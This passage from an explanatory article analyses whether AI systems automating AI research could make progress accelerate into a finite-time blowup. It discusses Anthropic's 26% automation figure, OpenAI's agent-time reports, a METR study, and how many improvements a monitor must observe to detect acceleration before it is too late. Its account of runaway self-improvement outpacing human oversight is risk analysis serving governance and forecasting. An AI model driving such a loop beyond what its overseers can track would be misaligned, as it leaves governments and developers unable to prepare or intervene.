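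A chain reaction with two kinds of event has a table of the same form, which lists how many events of each kind one event causes. The chain is supercritical when the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. The parallel between the two thresholds therefore extends to networks, since both compare an eigenvalue with 1. But an eigenvalue above 1 means exponential growth when the table counts events and a finite-time blowup when it counts doublings.

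An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out reaching the threshold. If software had the chess program's r of 0.83, adding a loop through chips with a strength of 0.17 would be enough. The chip loop would be much slower than the software loop, though, because chip factories take years to build.

### What the companies measure

GovAI supports its case with a figure from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's staff sorted the company's work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the data.

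The 26% figure doesn't mean that k is 0.26. It is a share of tasks, whereas k would count the improvements that each improvement causes. In a pile that has settled at a steady level, k does equal the share of neutrons that come from the pile's own fissions, but the share of tasks rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so it hasn't settled.

The 26% is not an estimate of r either. The simple software model assumes that AI does 100% of the research, and progress can still speed up if r is 2 or slow down if r is 0.5. The share does limit the present pace of research. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI can perform in Tadepalli's model, research could go at most about 2.2 times as fast as without AI, however cheap AI became.

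According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days to do. Calculating a growth rate from this would require success rates at two dates.

Even then, a doubled success rate would not mean that A had doubled. Suppose a company's agents finished 25% of three-hour tasks in one month and 50% six months later. If an AI system has a constant chance of failing per hour of human work, as in a model of Ord's, the time horizon would have doubled from 1.5 hours to 3. Estimating capability returns would still require knowing how much of the gain came from software, how fast the company's research effort was growing, and whether researchers had handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

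OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent running time for every human workday. If an agent's day contributed as much as a person's, that would quadruple research effort, and with a λ of 0.5 it would roughly double the pace of research. Li and colleagues point out that such figures are not estimates of effective effort or of r. OpenAI's computing power was growing at the same time, and its agents still needed people to steer them.

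It also matters which part of the work AI does. An AI system can do a quarter of a laboratory's work and still be poor at developing new methods. In a model where research needs every kind of task, the tasks AI can't do have the most influence on the pace. Still, AI can speed up the people who develop new methods without developing any itself.

METR attempted a more direct measurement by spending three months inside Anthropic to study its rate of progress. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's conclusions as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress dramatically, and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, which he calls a strong update. He is also more inclined to think that progress will accelerate after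 that, but calls this update moderate and complicated.

Davidson is right to separate the measured speed-up from the question of whether the feedback loop accelerates. He describes the loop as a series of steps: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which makes AI more capable. A measured speed-up is evidence about the early steps, but whether the loop accelerates also depends on the last step, where ideas get harder to find.

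GovAI wants governments to require companies to report how far they have automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and how they allocate research spending. Outsiders could use the data on progress and spending to make their own estimates of r, though the data on automation, which is the least useful for this, attracts the most attention.

### How many improvements an observer must see

Li and colleagues calculate how long a monitor would take to detect acceleration directly, without estimating r, under very favourable conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each raises A by the same percentage. If progress is steady, the average wait for the next improvement stays the same. If it is accelerating, each wait is on average a fixed percentage shorter than the one before. The monitor sees every improvement and knows both the initial average wait and exactly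 how fast the waits would shrink. It makes a single decision, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

The table uses GovAI's values of λ and β and a starting growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant.

| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements the monitor must see | Average time until it has seen them | Average time then left before the blowup |
|---|---|---|---|
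| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

A monitor finds out while most of the time is still left if progress comes in many small steps, but only after the pace has risen more than tenfold if it comes in doublings.

If each improvement changes the pace by a thousandth as much, the monitor needs only about a hundred times as many improvements. This is because each wait differs more from the steady case than the last one did, so the total evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements.

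Detecting acceleration is harder for real monitors. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that a monitor who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements as one who does. If the monitor doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect with that many.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. In AI research, a monitor would likewise see experiments and model releases and have to judge which of them made AI better.

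Even perfect knowledge of the exponents doesn't give a date. If each improvement doubles A, the blowup in this model has a 5% chance of coming within 9.7 months and a 5% chance of taking longer than 31.9 months. The relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the date gets closer. A government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready in time would have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In this example it is 4.5 months on the first day, so even starting then would be too late to have a 95% chance.

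### A measurement covers only part of the curve

Ord points out that returns measured over a finite period can't show whether growth will ever reach infinity, however good the data. The time to infinity is the sum of the times spent at each level of A, and every measured stretch adds a finite amount to it. Whether the total is finite therefore depends entirely on the levels that nobody has measured.

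Suppose a laboratory tracks a thousandfold rise in A, and a p of 1.39 fits every data point. A reaches infinity within weeks if progress keeps following that power law, but never does if A grows at a rate proportional to A·log(A) from that level on. The laboratory's data would be the same in both cases. A laboratory that measures a p of 0.9 can't rule out a blowup either, because the exponent might rise when AI takes over the last tasks that people do. In Tadepalli's model, too, the outcome depends on the returns in the limit where AI does almost everything, and no laboratory is close to that limit.

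A local estimate is still useful for local forecasts. If each of the last five doublings took about three-quarters as long as the one before, the next one probably will too. If a laboratory publishes its doubling times, anyone can check that prediction within months.
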